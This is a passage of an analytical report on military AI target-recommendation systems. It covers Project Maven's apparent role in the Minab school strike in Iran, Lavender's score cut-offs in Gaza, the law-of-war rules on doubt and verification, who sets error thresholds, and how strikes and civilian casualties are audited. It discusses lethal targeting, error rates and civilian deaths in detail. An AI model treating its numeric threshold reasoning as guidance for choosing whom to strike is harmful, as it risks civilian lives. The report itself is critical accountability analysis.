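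Other reporting gives Maven a larger role. The Washington Post found that during planning for the war, Maven suggested targets, provided their coordinates and ranked them by importance. People involved in the Pentagon's internal review later told Bloomberg that military records still labelled the school site as an IRGC facility and that Maven then recommended it as a target for the first day. They also said some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. According to EconoTimes' summary, work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts took minutes.

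These accounts are compatible. People failed to correct the label, and Maven passed it on to staff who had less time to question it. An analysis summarised in heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* attributes the strike to both the old data and the accelerated process. Just Security suggests that AI may have "laundered" the old label by giving it "a false aura of analytical confidence". A reviewer could have mistaken Maven's recommendation for new evidence when it only repeated the database entry.

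In the model of errors and review, the neglected database raised e, the share of nominations that were wrong. Excessive trust and a faster process would have lowered d, the share of mistakes that reviewers caught.

Albergotti's sources may well be right that AI could have found the school, but only if someone had used it to check. Software for comparing satellite pictures already existed, but reviewers would normally have requested a comparison only after noticing something odd, and it is unclear whether anyone did. The military could have run the same comparison on every old entry before the war.

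Bloomberg's account deserves more weight than the officials' early doubts because its sources took part in the review, though they are anonymous. The account does not establish that the children would have lived if the military had not used Maven. A former senior defence official told The Washington Post that he would be surprised if the site had not already been on a target list, and planners working by hand might have chosen it too.

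### What is still unknown

The public does not know who approved the strike on the school or what that person believed the building was. One of The Washington Post's sources said the military had identified it as a factory, while another mentioned an arms depot in the same area. In March, investigators did not know whether the DIA had newer information that it had failed to pass on.

It is also unclear how the building got on to the strike list. In *27 Years Later, Still Bombing the Wrong Targets*, the blogger dolos suggests that planners chose an aim point there before the building became a school and kept it in a contingency plan for years. That is plausible, but it is a guess. The school may instead have been one of the hundreds of locations the military added in the weeks before the war.

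The UN mission reported two cruise missiles in the attack, but Just Security describes three strikes. After the first strike, the principal reportedly moved pupils into a prayer room, which the second strike then hit. A quick look at the damage might have saved lives if the later missiles could still have been stopped, but nobody has established whether they could.

The UN mission found reasonable grounds to believe the attack was a war crime. Just Security argues that a mistake based on an old database entry would probably lack the intent required for a war crimes prosecution, although it could still break the law of war. President Donald Trump first blamed Iran. He later accepted that old intelligence or an American mistake was "possible", but doubted there could ever be a conclusive report.

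### Changes to Maven and to target reviews

Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have made dozens of changes to Maven since the strike, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), which summarises a Bloomberg report. The software can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military has also added more publicly available information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

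These changes could make review time more useful. Suppose the new check flags 90 percent of the 69 wrong entries in the earlier list and 10 percent of the 931 correct ones. Analysts would examine 155 flagged entries, 62 of them wrong. At half an hour each, this would take about 78 hours, compared with 500 for the whole list. But the check would miss seven wrong entries, and analysts might examine those less carefully because the software had not flagged them.

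Public information also has gaps. A school with a long online presence is relatively easy to find, but a warehouse that began sheltering displaced families last week may not appear on any map.

Maven still cannot correct the military's official databases. If it flags a school and a commander cancels the strike, the wrong label stays in the database until someone changes it, and could put the school on another list. The 2019 note shows how easily a correct observation can fail to reach that database. The Decoder reports that at least two other intelligence databases have never been connected to it.

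New warnings also help only if someone acts on them. CNN reported that commanders approved the targets despite warnings that their intelligence was too old. If commanders can still override warnings when they need targets quickly, better detection may only increase the number they override.

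## Who sets the thresholds

Senior commanders overrode the warnings about old intelligence before the Minab strike, and an investigator could trace that choice to them. For many thresholds, it is less obvious who is responsible. The law of war contains no percentages and governments seldom add any, so a junior officer or an engineer may choose the number that determines who counts as a target.

### What the law requires

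The main rules are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. The United States and Israel have not joined it, but many of its rules bind them as customary international law. Four of its articles are relevant to the settings.

- Article 50 requires an attacker who is in doubt about whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one.
- Article 51 forbids attacks on civilians and contains the proportionality rule against excessive civilian harm.
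- Article 52 limits attacks on objects to military objectives. In case of doubt, an attacker must presume that a house, school or place of worship is not in military use.
- Article 57 requires those who plan or decide on an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that the target is a military objective.

The treaty does not specify how much doubt is too much, how many deaths are excessive or how long a check should take. Its negotiators knew that "doubt" was vague. Britain and Belgium proposed ending the presumption of civilian status once there were reasonable grounds to suppose that a person was about to commit a hostile act. The conference rejected that amendment and left the required level of certainty unsettled, as Schmitt and Schauss recount in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019).

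Governments have since answered the question in different ways. Law professor Adil Haque compares several of their answers in Just Security's *Ambiguity in the Conduct of Hostilities*.

| Country or organisation | Doubt that rules out an attack |
|---|---|
| Netherlands, Spain | Any doubt |
| Britain, France | Substantial doubt, unless holding fire would endanger troops or the military situation |
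| International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) | Varies with the target's value and the harm a mistake would do |

An officer who is 85 percent sure of a target would have to hold fire under the Dutch wording, but a British officer with the same evidence might decide that the remaining doubt was not substantial.

### "Reasonable certainty" and its critics

The US Joint Chiefs of Staff defined positive identification as "reasonable certainty" that an object of attack is a legitimate military target. Israel said it had applied the same "reasonable certainty" standard to people and buildings in its 2014 war in Gaza, according to Just Security's *“Reasonable Certainty” vs “Near Certainty” in Military Targeting*.

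John Merriam, a US Army lawyer quoted in the article, objects that the phrase suggests a fixed quantity of evidence. In his view, the law requires only a reasonable judgement, and what is reasonable depends on the situation. A headquarters with plenty of intelligence and time may need to be almost certain, while a soldier under fire needs much less certainty.

Michael Schmitt also rejects a single threshold, arguing in *Handling Uncertainty in the Law of Attack* (Articles of War, 2023) that the law tolerates more doubt when a target is more valuable and less when a mistake would do more harm. This resembles the formula from the discussion of Lavender's cut-off, p > C ÷ (C + V), in which a higher value V lowers the probability a commander needs.

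Suppose a commander gives killing an enemy leader four times the weight of mistakenly killing a civilian. Pure balancing of this kind then permits a strike on anyone with more than a 20 percent chance of being that leader, including people who are probably civilians. Haque (2012), in *Killing in the Fog of War*, considers this a fatal defect. He would forbid any attack unless the attacker reasonably believes the target is a combatant, and he has since specified that the belief must rest on a clear preponderance of reliable evidence. Only above that minimum would he let the required certainty vary with the stakes.

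*Deontological Distinction in War* (2019), a reply to Haque, would drop the reference to belief and require only that the evidence make it more likely than not that the target is a combatant. Geoffrey Corn, another law professor, borrows a set of increasingly strict standards from American law on police searches. As Schmitt and Schauss summarise it, attacks on enemy troops and equipment would require reasonable suspicion, attacks on civilians who have joined the fighting would require a preponderance of evidence, and attacks on irregular fighters far from any battlefield would require clear and convincing proof.

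Schmitt's position is closer to Haque's than his talk of balancing suggests. In 2016 he and two colleagues urged the Pentagon to recognise a presumption of civilian status whenever the preponderance of evidence points to it, or whenever an officer is not "fairly confident" that the target is lawful.

Both scholars' approaches also imply that an attacker needs more certainty about a junior militant at home than about a senior commander, because killing the junior man achieves less. Haque suggests that near-certainty might be necessary for a member of an armed group who does only minor administrative work. Abraham's sources said analysts did the opposite, examining senior commanders carefully and spending 20 seconds on each junior militant.

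### The 2023 revision of the US manual

The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* is its main statement of what the law requires of American forces. The 2015 edition denied that customary law included a presumption of civilian status. According to Articles of War's *The Civilian Presumption Misnomer*, the old text warned that such a presumption would probably increase the danger to civilians, presumably because it would give fighters more reason to pose as civilians.

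In July 2023 the Pentagon reversed its position. Commanders must now presume that a person or object is protected unless the available information indicates a military objective. The revision also added a section on the duty to verify targets, which Haque had criticised the earlier edition for leaving out.

The new text still lets commanders attack despite some doubt if they act in good faith and take feasible precautions. They may consider the time and resources available, the danger to their own forces, the expected military advantage and the risk to civilians from a mistake. The Department of Defense said the law did not prevent commanders from "acting at the speed of relevance". In *The Limited Impact of Changes to the Defense Department’s Law of War Manual*, Voss (2023) argues that the revision created confusion about how to apply it.

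Software makes the ambiguity of "indicates" more important, because a high score from a recommender does "indicate" a military objective, at least in the everyday sense of the word. If a commander accepts the score as enough, the software can overturn the presumption for thousands of people at once, and whoever chose the cut-off has decided how high a score that takes. The Manual's general test of reasonableness applies to that decision, but it doesn't specify a number.

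### Whether an error rate can justify a strike

A list that really was 90 percent correct would pass several of these tests. That rate is a clear preponderance, and many officers would call it reasonable certainty. This is the main argument for relying on a measured error rate.

Supporters of AI target recommendation can argue that all evidence about a person is partly statistical. An officer believes an informant who has usually been right, and could believe a program for the same reason. A score from a tested program may deserve more trust than the hunch of an analyst whose accuracy nobody has measured.

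A commander also can't avoid all mistakes by examining every target separately. If 1,000 strikes each have a 99 percent chance of being right, the chance that all are right is about one in 23,000. Knowing in advance that some strikes will be mistaken can't by itself make the strikes unlawful, because then almost no large air campaign would be lawful.

The argument is weaker against the duty to verify in Article 57, which concerns whether an officer did the checking that was feasible. A strike could break Article 57 even if it satisfied Article 50, which concerns the doubt that remains after the check.

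Suppose software marks ten men, each with a 90 percent chance of being a militant. A file already in the office shows that one of them is using a phone his brother gave him. An officer who opens the file can remove that man from the list, but one who relies on the error rate will bomb all ten. The rate is accurate in both cases, but it can't establish whether the officer should have opened the file.

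Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, gives the most detailed account of where an error rate belongs in the legal analysis. He divides the use of a recommender into stages:

1. Deciding which people or objects the law allows an attacker to target.
2. Choosing a method for sorting targets from everyone else.
3. Choosing the features that will mark someone as a target.
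4. Classifying each person or object.
5. Identifying and locating the target for the attack.

Wolf argues that the duty to verify applies at every stage, because a failure at any of them can kill a civilian. He imagines planners who carefully gather evidence that a factory is a military objective, then order pilots to bomb from so high that they cannot tell it from nearby civilian factories. The pilots may then bomb the wrong factory despite the planners' research.

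By this reasoning, a sample check like Lavender's is a precaution at the second stage, because it helps a military decide whether the method is good enough to use. It does not replace feasible checks at the fourth and fifth stages. A military that uses a recommender has to go through both of those stages for the same person. A soldier who meets an enemy fighter only has to recognise him as a fighter, but officers using Lavender and "Where's Daddy?" had to decide that a man was a militant and later establish that the person entering a house was that man.

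Wolf accepts that longer reviews and stricter standards have military drawbacks. He considers a precaution feasible when its benefit to civilians outweighs its military drawbacks, but he does not require the two to be proportionate in the way that expected civilian harm and military advantage must be.

An attacker could use this to weaken the duty. A military that generates more targets has less time to check each one, and could then claim that longer checks are not feasible. Woodcock and Dorsey similarly warn that fast operations could gradually become the standard for judging what a reasonable commander would do. One objection is that the attacker chose the number of targets and can leave the unchecked ones for another day, though this is less persuasive when the target is about to fire.

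Checking each target also achieves little if the evidence cannot distinguish civilians from fighters. In September 2015 coalition aircraft bombed two homes in Mosul, killing four members of the Razzo family. Intelligence had linked a neighbouring building to Islamic State. Drones had filmed the homes for 95 minutes over three days and recorded unarmed men opening a gate for cars. The coalition's investigators interpreted this as "access control" and concluded that the targeting process was sound.

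Haque replies that men open gates at family homes too. If they are equally likely to do so at a home and at a militant headquarters, seeing a man open a gate doesn't change the probability that the building is a headquarters. The reported voice check of people on Lavender's list had the same flaw. Verification requires evidence that would probably look different if the target were civilian.

Evidence that a site is civilian is sometimes easy to find. Marko Milanovic, an international lawyer, points out that journalists identified the Minab school as civilian using only open sources. Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* takes this as a sign that the military could feasibly have done the same.

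Another defence of the statistical approach is that software may make fewer mistakes than people. *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) objects that armed forces use the two together, so they should be judged on how well they work in combination. Even if a program makes fewer mistakes than most analysts, an officer must still read a file that would correct one of its errors.

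The critics therefore have the better argument when the target is a man asleep at home and there are records to check. Relying on an error rate is easier to defend for an air defence crew with seconds to act and nothing else to consult. Israel's official position is that an analyst examines every target, not that checking a sample is enough. It thus concedes that the law requires individual checks and disputes only the claim that they were not done.

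### Political leaders and defence ministries

Governments can set stricter standards than the law does. In 2013, the Obama administration announced rules for counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields that required "near certainty" that the target was present and that no civilians would be hurt. In his first term, Trump reportedly lowered the standard for the target's presence to "reasonable certainty" but kept the standard for civilian harm. The president could also suspend or change any of the restrictions for a particular operation or area.

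Neither version settled how certain officials must be that a man is a terrorist, which is the judgment a recommender informs. Just Security points out that near certainty that a named man is in a house is different from near certainty that he is a terrorist. The Obama rules left the standard of proof for his status to lower-level military guidance. One could argue that an official who is nearly certain no civilian will die must also be nearly certain that the target is not a civilian, but it is unclear whether the Trump administration read its rules that way.

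President Joe Biden restored the stricter standard in 2022, and in February 2025 Hegseth reportedly gave commanders more freedom to order strikes away from battlefields. The law still applies when a president withdraws such policies. Just Security argues that the law alone may require a standard close to near certainty when officials have weeks to gather intelligence and several chances to strike, though it cautions that this may not hold in intense fighting.

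Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's best-known policy on military AI, barely covers software that recommends targets, and it sets no maximum error rate. The 2023 version requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and that senior officials review certain autonomous weapons before the military develops and fields them. The directive applies to weapon systems, and it mentions software that cues targets for an operator as one function of a semi-autonomous weapon, a category it generally exempts from the senior review. A separate program that ranks names or buildings for an intelligence cell can fall outside that review altogether.

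International talks have a similar gap. Scharf and Bazzy (2026) observe in *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes* that UN expert groups have focused on banning fully autonomous weapons, while systems such as Lavender and the Gospel leave the final decision to people.

Hegseth's AI strategy of January 2026 encourages speed more directly. He told the department to accept that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not fully behave as its users intend. He also wanted the newest commercial models in military use within 30 days of public release. The strategy doesn't set a tolerable share of wrong targets. But an officer choosing between a cut-off that needs another month of testing and one that is ready today would have little doubt that the secretary preferred the one that is ready.

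When a defence ministry sets only general principles, commanders may have to improvise their own ways of judging AI systems. Australia's defence department, for example, adopted an AI policy in March 2026 that requires lawful use and proportionate controls, but it was still reviewing how to turn these into a standard for operations. The Cove (2026), an Australian Army website, tells a commander who had to improvise a way of judging an AI system that the method was right only by luck, and that the next commander might not be as lucky.

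### Commanders and military lawyers

The table summarises who reportedly controls each setting in the United States and Israel.

| Setting | United States | Israel |
|---|---|---|
| Who or what counts as a target | Rules of engagement, with legal advice | Military command, with legal advice |
| Score cut-off | Joint targeting doctrine names no approver | Unit 8200's data scientists, according to their head; officers also lowered it, according to B. |
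| Extent of review | Commanders, within doctrine; vetting is optional | An analyst must examine each target, according to the IDF; officers say the army waived this |
| Bystander limit | Rules of engagement, with higher approval above the limit | Military orders, which reportedly let mid-ranking officers approve strikes |

Both militaries have given much more thought to who may approve bystander deaths than to who may choose a cut-off. In the war against Islamic State, a strike expected to kill 15 civilians needed special permission from the head of US Central Command, according to Peter Gersten, an American general whom Abraham cites. No comparable rule is publicly known for an officer who wants to raise the accepted error rate of a target list from 10 to 15 percent. On a list of 1,000 people, that change would wrongly mark 50 more people for death.

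Under American doctrine, several people share the duty to verify targets. According to Just Security's analysis of Minab, the Defense Intelligence Agency supplied the target data, but Central Command's targeting officers, its lawyers and the approving commander were all responsible for confirming that the target was lawful. Each could therefore assume that another had checked the label.

A threshold can also change because nobody enforces it. Woodcock and Dorsey cite a former Defense Intelligence Agency analyst who said in a documentary that the rules required staff to revalidate fully developed targets every three to five years. He said analysts repeatedly warned their superiors that records had gone years without review, and that the leadership considered the level of maintenance acceptable. If he is right, the agency's leaders in effect set a much longer age limit than the written one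 by accepting the backlog.

In Israel, the military's International Law Department advises on whom the forces may attack and how. An officer, A., told Abraham that the department had never before given such "sweeping approval" for so many bystander deaths. He objected to the number of civilians that officers could kill along with a Hamas soldier, but not to the rule that any Hamas soldier was a lawful target. The IDF says it weighs the harm and advantage of each attack individually. An intelligence official told The Washington Post, in a report carried by the NZ Herald, that an officer must sign off on any recommendation from the military's "big data processing" systems.

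A signature approving a recommendation doesn't show who chose the settings behind it. One officer, whose superiors had approved the home-tracking software, added about 1,200 people to it on his own initiative, which put more families at risk. He told Abraham that, in retrospect, it seemed a serious decision, and that "such decisions were not made at high levels".

### Engineers and vendors

The head of data science at Unit 8200, identified only as Colonel Yoav, described in a 2023 talk in Tel Aviv how his team searched for militants. The team started with known members of a group, found their circle of contacts and the features they shared, and then, he said, "We rank the results and determine the threshold." The Jerusalem Post's *IDF Unit 8200 commander reveals cyber use to target Hamas commander* adds that the team used feedback from intelligence officers to improve the algorithm. These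 methods helped produce 200 new targets during the ten-day war of May 2021, a task that he said had sometimes taken almost a year.

Colonel Yoav also told the audience that "people of flesh and blood take the decisions". Abraham quoted Yoav's line about the threshold and added in brackets that it was the threshold for attacking a target. Yoav may instead have meant the score at which a name went to an intelligence officer for examination, which would fit the rest of his talk.

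A technical choice can become policy when commanders change how it is used. An engineer choosing which names to show analysts has good reason to set a low cut-off score, because analysts can discard a wrong name but won't see a militant the system leaves out. If commanders later stop requiring analysts to check the names, the same cut-off determines who may be killed. The engineer who set it may not know that its purpose has changed.

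Labels can have the same effect. Schmitt and Schauss, like the US government, believe that any member of an organised armed group is a lawful target. The ICRC would allow attacks only on members whose continuous role is to fight, and would treat the rest as civilians unless they take a direct part in hostilities. An engineer who labels a Hamas cook as a "militant" in the training data has followed the broader view, perhaps without knowing it is disputed. Abraham's source said the training data also included civil defence workers. Labelling them as militants is hard to defend under either view, unless they had some other role.

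People may not choose all of the features. Yossi Sariel wrote in his 2021 book that people would choose the first features for a target machine, but that over time the machine would find features on its own. If nobody has a list of the features, it is difficult to carry out Wolf's third stage, at which someone should ask whether civilians also have a feature.

Settings that nobody chose also affect who becomes a target. One of Abraham's sources said that Lavender marked some minors as targets. Militants were normally over 17, he said, "but that was not a condition". An age filter would have been simple to add wherever the records included dates of birth. Without one, the system could put a 16-year-old on the list even though no official had decided that it should.

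Retraining the model can also change how many people a threshold covers. Suppose a commander approves as a target everyone who scores above 80, which is 10,000 people. Engineers then retrain the model on new data, scores rise slightly across the population, and 14,000 people now score above 80. The written order has not changed, but it covers 4,000 more people, and nobody has measured the error rate among them.

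Vendors influence thresholds through the defaults they ship. Users of Palantir's collateral damage tool can set the search radius, but a busy user may leave it at the default. The same would be true of a detection program that hides results below a certain confidence level. The company's engineers could choose that level to avoid cluttering the screen, and a military that never asked about it would be accepting the engineers' judgement of how many mistakes to show.

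### Whether commanders are answerable anyway

A serious objection to the concern about engineers is that a commander who orders a strike is responsible for it, whatever software suggested the target. *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* (2022) argues that even with autonomous weapons, the state remains responsible because a commander has to authorise their use lawfully. The argument is stronger for a recommender, since a person also approves each target. Dorsey and Moffett, who are very critical of military AI, likewise write for the Lieber Institute that relying on it does not absolve commanders.

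Commanders also have little excuse for not knowing the cut-off. Wolf quotes a report to the prosecutor of the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, which concluded that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about potential targets. A commander who adopts a recommender without asking how often it is wrong has arguably failed in that duty before the first strike. *The Overlooked Importance of Intelligence Analysis in IHL* similarly argues that a reasonable decision depends on a fair evaluation of the sources, data and methods behind an intelligence assessment. A commander who is given only a name and a score cannot make that evaluation.

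The objection is right about responsibility, but holding a particular person to account is harder. A war crimes prosecution over Minab would probably fail for lack of intent, so Just Security considers dereliction of duty, an offence under Article 92 of the US military's legal code, a more realistic charge. A prosecutor would have to show that someone had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and failed to carry it out, but not that anyone meant to hit a school.

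That charge is strongest when a rule assigns the duty to a specific person. If an order makes a named officer responsible for approving Lavender's cut-off, and he lets others lower it without a new test, he is responsible for the failure. If no order mentions the cut-off, the engineer can say that he built what the officers asked for, the junior officer that he used the settings he was given, and the commander that he approved a system others had tested. Woodcock and Dorsey conclude that legal responsibility remains when AI is used but is harder to attribute, because it is difficult to trace what each person knew.

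Article 92 also applies only to uniformed personnel, so a prosecutor could not use it against a company's engineers or a civilian official who pressed for speed.

Commanders could close much of this gap with an ordinary written order. Before approving a list, a commander could require a statement of the cut-off, the definition used to label the training data, and the error rate among people just above the cut-off. The approval would lapse if anyone changed the cut-off, retrained the model or broadened the definition. Under such an order, on the day B. described, when his unit ran out of targets and lowered the cut-off, someone would have had to ask the commander to approve the additional mistakes.

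## How the thresholds are audited

A commander who approves a target list with a stated error rate trusts whoever measured that rate. Testers and lawyers can check a recommender before a military uses it, the military can review its own strikes afterwards, and journalists and monitoring groups can investigate from outside.

### Testing and legal review before use

Developers test whether software meets its specification, and these tests can measure a recommender's precision on test data. Operational tests are more demanding because ordinary users try the system with the time pressure and patchy data they would face in a war. Only operational tests can show how many of the recommender's mistakes reviewers catch.

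Lawyers separately review whether new weapons are legal. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that acquires a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Pentagon policy also requires legal reviews of new weapons.

It is unclear whether a recommender falls under Article 36. The treaty covers methods of warfare as well as weapons, and choosing whom to bomb by ranking a population by score looks like a method, especially when officers act on the scores with little further checking. The counterargument is that a recommender is office software, since it harms nobody until a person acts on its output. Even if Article 36 does apply, a single review before purchase would be little help in judging a cut-off that officers lowered a year later.

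In 2026, Shoker and Dorsey proposed requiring states to prove, before deployment, that targeting software can operate within the law of war. They want the model, its data, the people using it, the command structure and the pace of work tested together. They point out that AI companies' own safety tests leave out military decision support and the law of war.

They do not specify a test, but testers could hide 50 known mistakes among 1,000 nominations during an exercise and give reviewers a wartime workload. If the reviewers catch 20, then d, the share of mistakes caught, is 0.4. Repeating the exercise at twice the pace would show how much accuracy reviewers lose by working faster. Because the law sets no passing score, such a test cannot settle whether a strike is proportionate, but it would give lawyers a measured rate to judge.

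### Cuts to the offices that check

The Pentagon's Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation oversees realistic testing of major American weapons. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered deep cuts to the office in May 2025. The table combines figures for that office and the Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which advises commanders on avoiding civilian harm.

| | Before | After |
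|---|---|---|
| Testing office: authorised civilian posts | 126 | 30 |
| Testing office: programmes overseen | 265 | 173 |
| Civilian protection centre: staff | About 40 | 9 |

The testing figures come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress. Lawmakers quote them in a letter published by Senator Warren's office (2026). The centre's figures come from the Pentagon's own annual report, which Shoker and Dorsey cite.

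The testing office had about two programmes for each authorised civilian post before the cuts and almost six afterwards. Defense News (2025) reported that the office had 94 staff, including military personnel, fewer than its 126 posts, and that the order would leave 46. Hegseth said a review had found redundant work that the law did not require and that slowed deployment of the best systems.

According to GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the changes streamlined some processes, but the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The order also ended the office's contract support, which left staff without access to a central store of test data for about two months. By the end of July 2026, the Pentagon had removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website. Military Times (2026) reported that Congress had asked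 for an account of how the reorganisation affected testing but had not received one by May.

New systems can also bypass the office. GAO counted roughly 110 efforts on a fast-track route for prototyping and fielding, and only 15 were on the office's oversight list. GAO warned that the armed services might be using such routes to avoid operational testing. A recommender bought this way could reach commanders without the office examining it.

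The Pentagon's 2022 plan on civilian harm set 11 objectives. By February 2025, the department had mostly completed seven and partly completed the other four, according to its inspector general (DoD OIG, 2026). Officials then proposed scrapping or shrinking much of the programme. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had announced no decision by April 2026, but offices stopped work anyway, and none of the objectives was fully in place by the plan's deadline. The steering committee, which had met seven times, held no meetings between December 2024 and September 2025.

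The Army also stopped funding a database of civilian harm that was due to start operating in October 2025. On the day the inspector general's findings came out, the American commander of the Iran war said the United States had no means to corroborate reports of strikes on schools and hospitals. The Intercept (2026) notes that the database could have helped corroborate such reports.

The inspector general concluded that the Pentagon might be breaking a civilian-harm policy that federal law requires it to have. The Joint Staff disputed several of the findings and wanted the report to say that the Pentagon still met its legal duties. The inspector general replied that the Joint Staff had sent no new evidence.

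### What the military checks after a strike

American battle damage assessment has three stages. Analysts first judge from early reports and pictures whether the weapon hit and what physical damage it did. They then examine whether the target can still perform its function. Finally, they review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to judge how the strike affected the enemy's wider system, such as its air defences or supply network.

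In the first two stages, analysts can record a mistaken strike as a success because they assume the target folder describes the building correctly. The third stage is more likely to expose the mistake because analysts look at much more evidence, although they still mainly measure military effect.

A civilian casualty assessment begins with an allegation or a report from the military's own staff. In the American campaign against Islamic State, assessors called a case "credible" if a strike had more likely than not caused civilian casualties. They rejected many other cases because they found no record of a strike at the reported time and place, or considered the evidence too weak.

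A commander can also appoint an officer to investigate how a strike went wrong. The officer can question the people involved and recommend discipline or changes in procedure. These investigations can lack independence, as with Fogarty's inquiry into the Vincennes, because the command under investigation may choose the investigator or control the report.

### The Minab investigation

Analysts finished the first two stages for the Minab school within a week, and the results indicated that the United States was responsible. Three sources told Cohen of CNN that nobody had ordered the third stage by early July, although the Defense Intelligence Agency almost always carries it out after a noteworthy strike. They called the omission unprecedented.

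A US official gave CNN a different explanation, saying that the Pentagon's separate investigation was meant to replace the third stage and that the two could not run at the same time. One of CNN's sources said they could have run together. The official has a reasonable point about independence, because the DIA supplied the outdated target data and would have been reviewing its own work. But the third stage would not have assigned blame, and investigators could have treated it as one piece of evidence among several.

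The sources suspected that senior leaders also wanted to avoid a repeat of what followed the 2025 strikes on Iran. A third-stage DIA assessment that year contradicted Trump's claim that the American strikes had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear capabilities, and the agency's director later lost his job.

The Pentagon gave the Minab investigation to a general from outside Central Command, which had run the strike. In April 2026 he submitted his findings to Central Command, which has held the report since. A US official said the command needed to look further because the failures went back years. CNN's sources said Central Command had "locked down" the interviews so only a handful of officers could see them. If so, officers still choosing targets in Iran could not learn from the mistake.

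A US official told the Associated Press (2026) that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school had been hit. About two dozen Democratic senators demanded an unclassified account in July, and Human Rights Watch's *Iran* had already called for the Pentagon's report to be published and for a congressional hearing covering the role of AI. The Pentagon had still not released the report by late October.

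Some of the Pentagon investigators' findings on the strike on an Iranian primary school have leaked. According to CCTV's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of American reporting, some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir replied that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it, so each side had apparently left the check to the other.

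### Israel's fact-finding mechanism

Israel set up its General Staff fact-finding mechanism in 2014 to examine incidents in which its forces may have broken the law. Officers from outside the chain of command gather evidence and pass it to the Military Advocate General, the military's chief lawyer, who decides whether to open a criminal investigation. The Advocate General's department also advises on targeting rules, which creates a potential conflict of interest when a rule itself may have caused the deaths.

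The mechanism can work quickly. On 1 April 2024 Israeli drones killed seven aid workers from World Central Kitchen, an international food charity. Within days the military published findings that its officers had mistaken the workers for Hamas gunmen, and it dismissed two of the officers. The dead included citizens of several allied countries, whose governments were demanding answers.

Action on Armed Violence, a British research group, found reports of 52 incidents between October 2023 and June 2025 that the Israeli military said it had investigated or would investigate. The incidents involved the deaths of 1,303 Palestinians. In 46 of them, the military had either found no fault or announced no outcome. One led to a prison sentence, for abusing detainees. The group worked from news reports, so it could have missed cases, and some of the investigations may still produce charges. The military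 says it examines exceptional incidents and refers them for criminal investigation if there is reasonable suspicion of an offence.

This kind of mechanism is used to find exceptional incidents. A strike that follows the approved cut-off and bystander limit is not exceptional, even if the target was wrongly identified, an error the army had expected to make in some cases.

### The New York Times casualty files

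The New York Times sued for the American military's casualty assessments for Iraq and Syria. It received 1,311 of at least 2,866, covering September 2014 to January 2018. Khan's reporting, republished by The Pulitzer Prizes, compared these records with what people found on the ground.

The military judged 216 of the 1,311 cases credible, about 16 percent. It recommended a full investigation in fewer than 12 percent of those, or at most 25 cases. Its officials interviewed survivors or witnesses in only two cases. Often the command that approved a strike also assessed it, and assessors dismissed claims because a short video showed no bodies in the rubble. None of the records contained a finding of wrongdoing.

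Reporters visited the sites of 60 credible incidents and about three dozen others that the military had rejected or not yet assessed. At 35 of the credible sites they found the exact point of impact and people who had been there. They then checked names against death certificates, identity papers and hospital records. The reporters found hundreds of deaths that the military had not counted.

The Times had fewer than half of the assessments and did not choose its sites at random, so its results do not give an error rate for the air campaign. Some witnesses were recalling events from years earlier. The findings about procedure are firmer because they come from the military's own paperwork. A spokesman for Central Command said the military investigated each credible case and tried to learn from its mistakes. But Lewis, who had tried to analyse the files as a group for an official study in 2018,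 said almost all of his findings were cut from the study.

Official reporting has sometimes come closer to outside counts since then. In its report on 2025, the Pentagon accepted that two strikes in Yemen had killed 80 and 68 civilians, and that a third had killed five. Airwars' *The U.S. accepts killing more than 140 civilians in just two strikes* (2026) gives a minimum of 224 deaths in at least 30 incidents for that seven-week campaign. The Pentagon accepted about two-thirds of that number of deaths but only about a tenth of the incidents. Airwars had referred all three accepted cases to the military. Airwars also credits the United States as one of the few countries whose military publishes such reports.

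### Named fighters among Gaza's dead

In August 2025 the Guardian, +972 Magazine and Local Call reported on a classified Israeli military intelligence database of 47,653 named members of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. That May, the database listed about 8,900 of them as dead or probably dead. Gaza's health ministry had counted about 53,000 deaths by then. Named fighters therefore made up 17 percent of the dead, which suggests that as many as 83 percent were civilians.

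This method has the advantage of using names, whereas public claims about dead fighters often rest on estimates by the units that did the shooting. An intelligence source told the reporters that troops in the field tended to report dead civilians as militants. The IDF said the figures in the report were incorrect but did not say which ones.

The 17 percent figure for fighters is too low if Israel killed fighters whose names it did not know. If the 53,000 dead included 10,000 of these unnamed fighters, the civilian share would fall to 64 percent. The database may also contain civilians. If officers entered a man's name because software wrongly marked him as a fighter, the audit would also count his death as a success.

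Even an exact figure for the civilian share of deaths would not show how often the army chose the wrong target, because the dead civilians include people misidentified as targets, bystanders and people killed in ground fighting. An auditor would need to know the intended target of each strike to tell these groups apart.

### Somalia before and after Maven

American special forces began using Maven's image recognition in Somalia in December 2017, according to Manson's book. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) compares Airwars' records of alleged American strikes there before and after that date. The last row is based on the summary of the results in Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven AI Rollout in Somalia Was Followed by a Threefold Rise* (2026).

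| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Minimum civilian deaths | 25 | 79 |
| Strikes with reported civilian harm | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |

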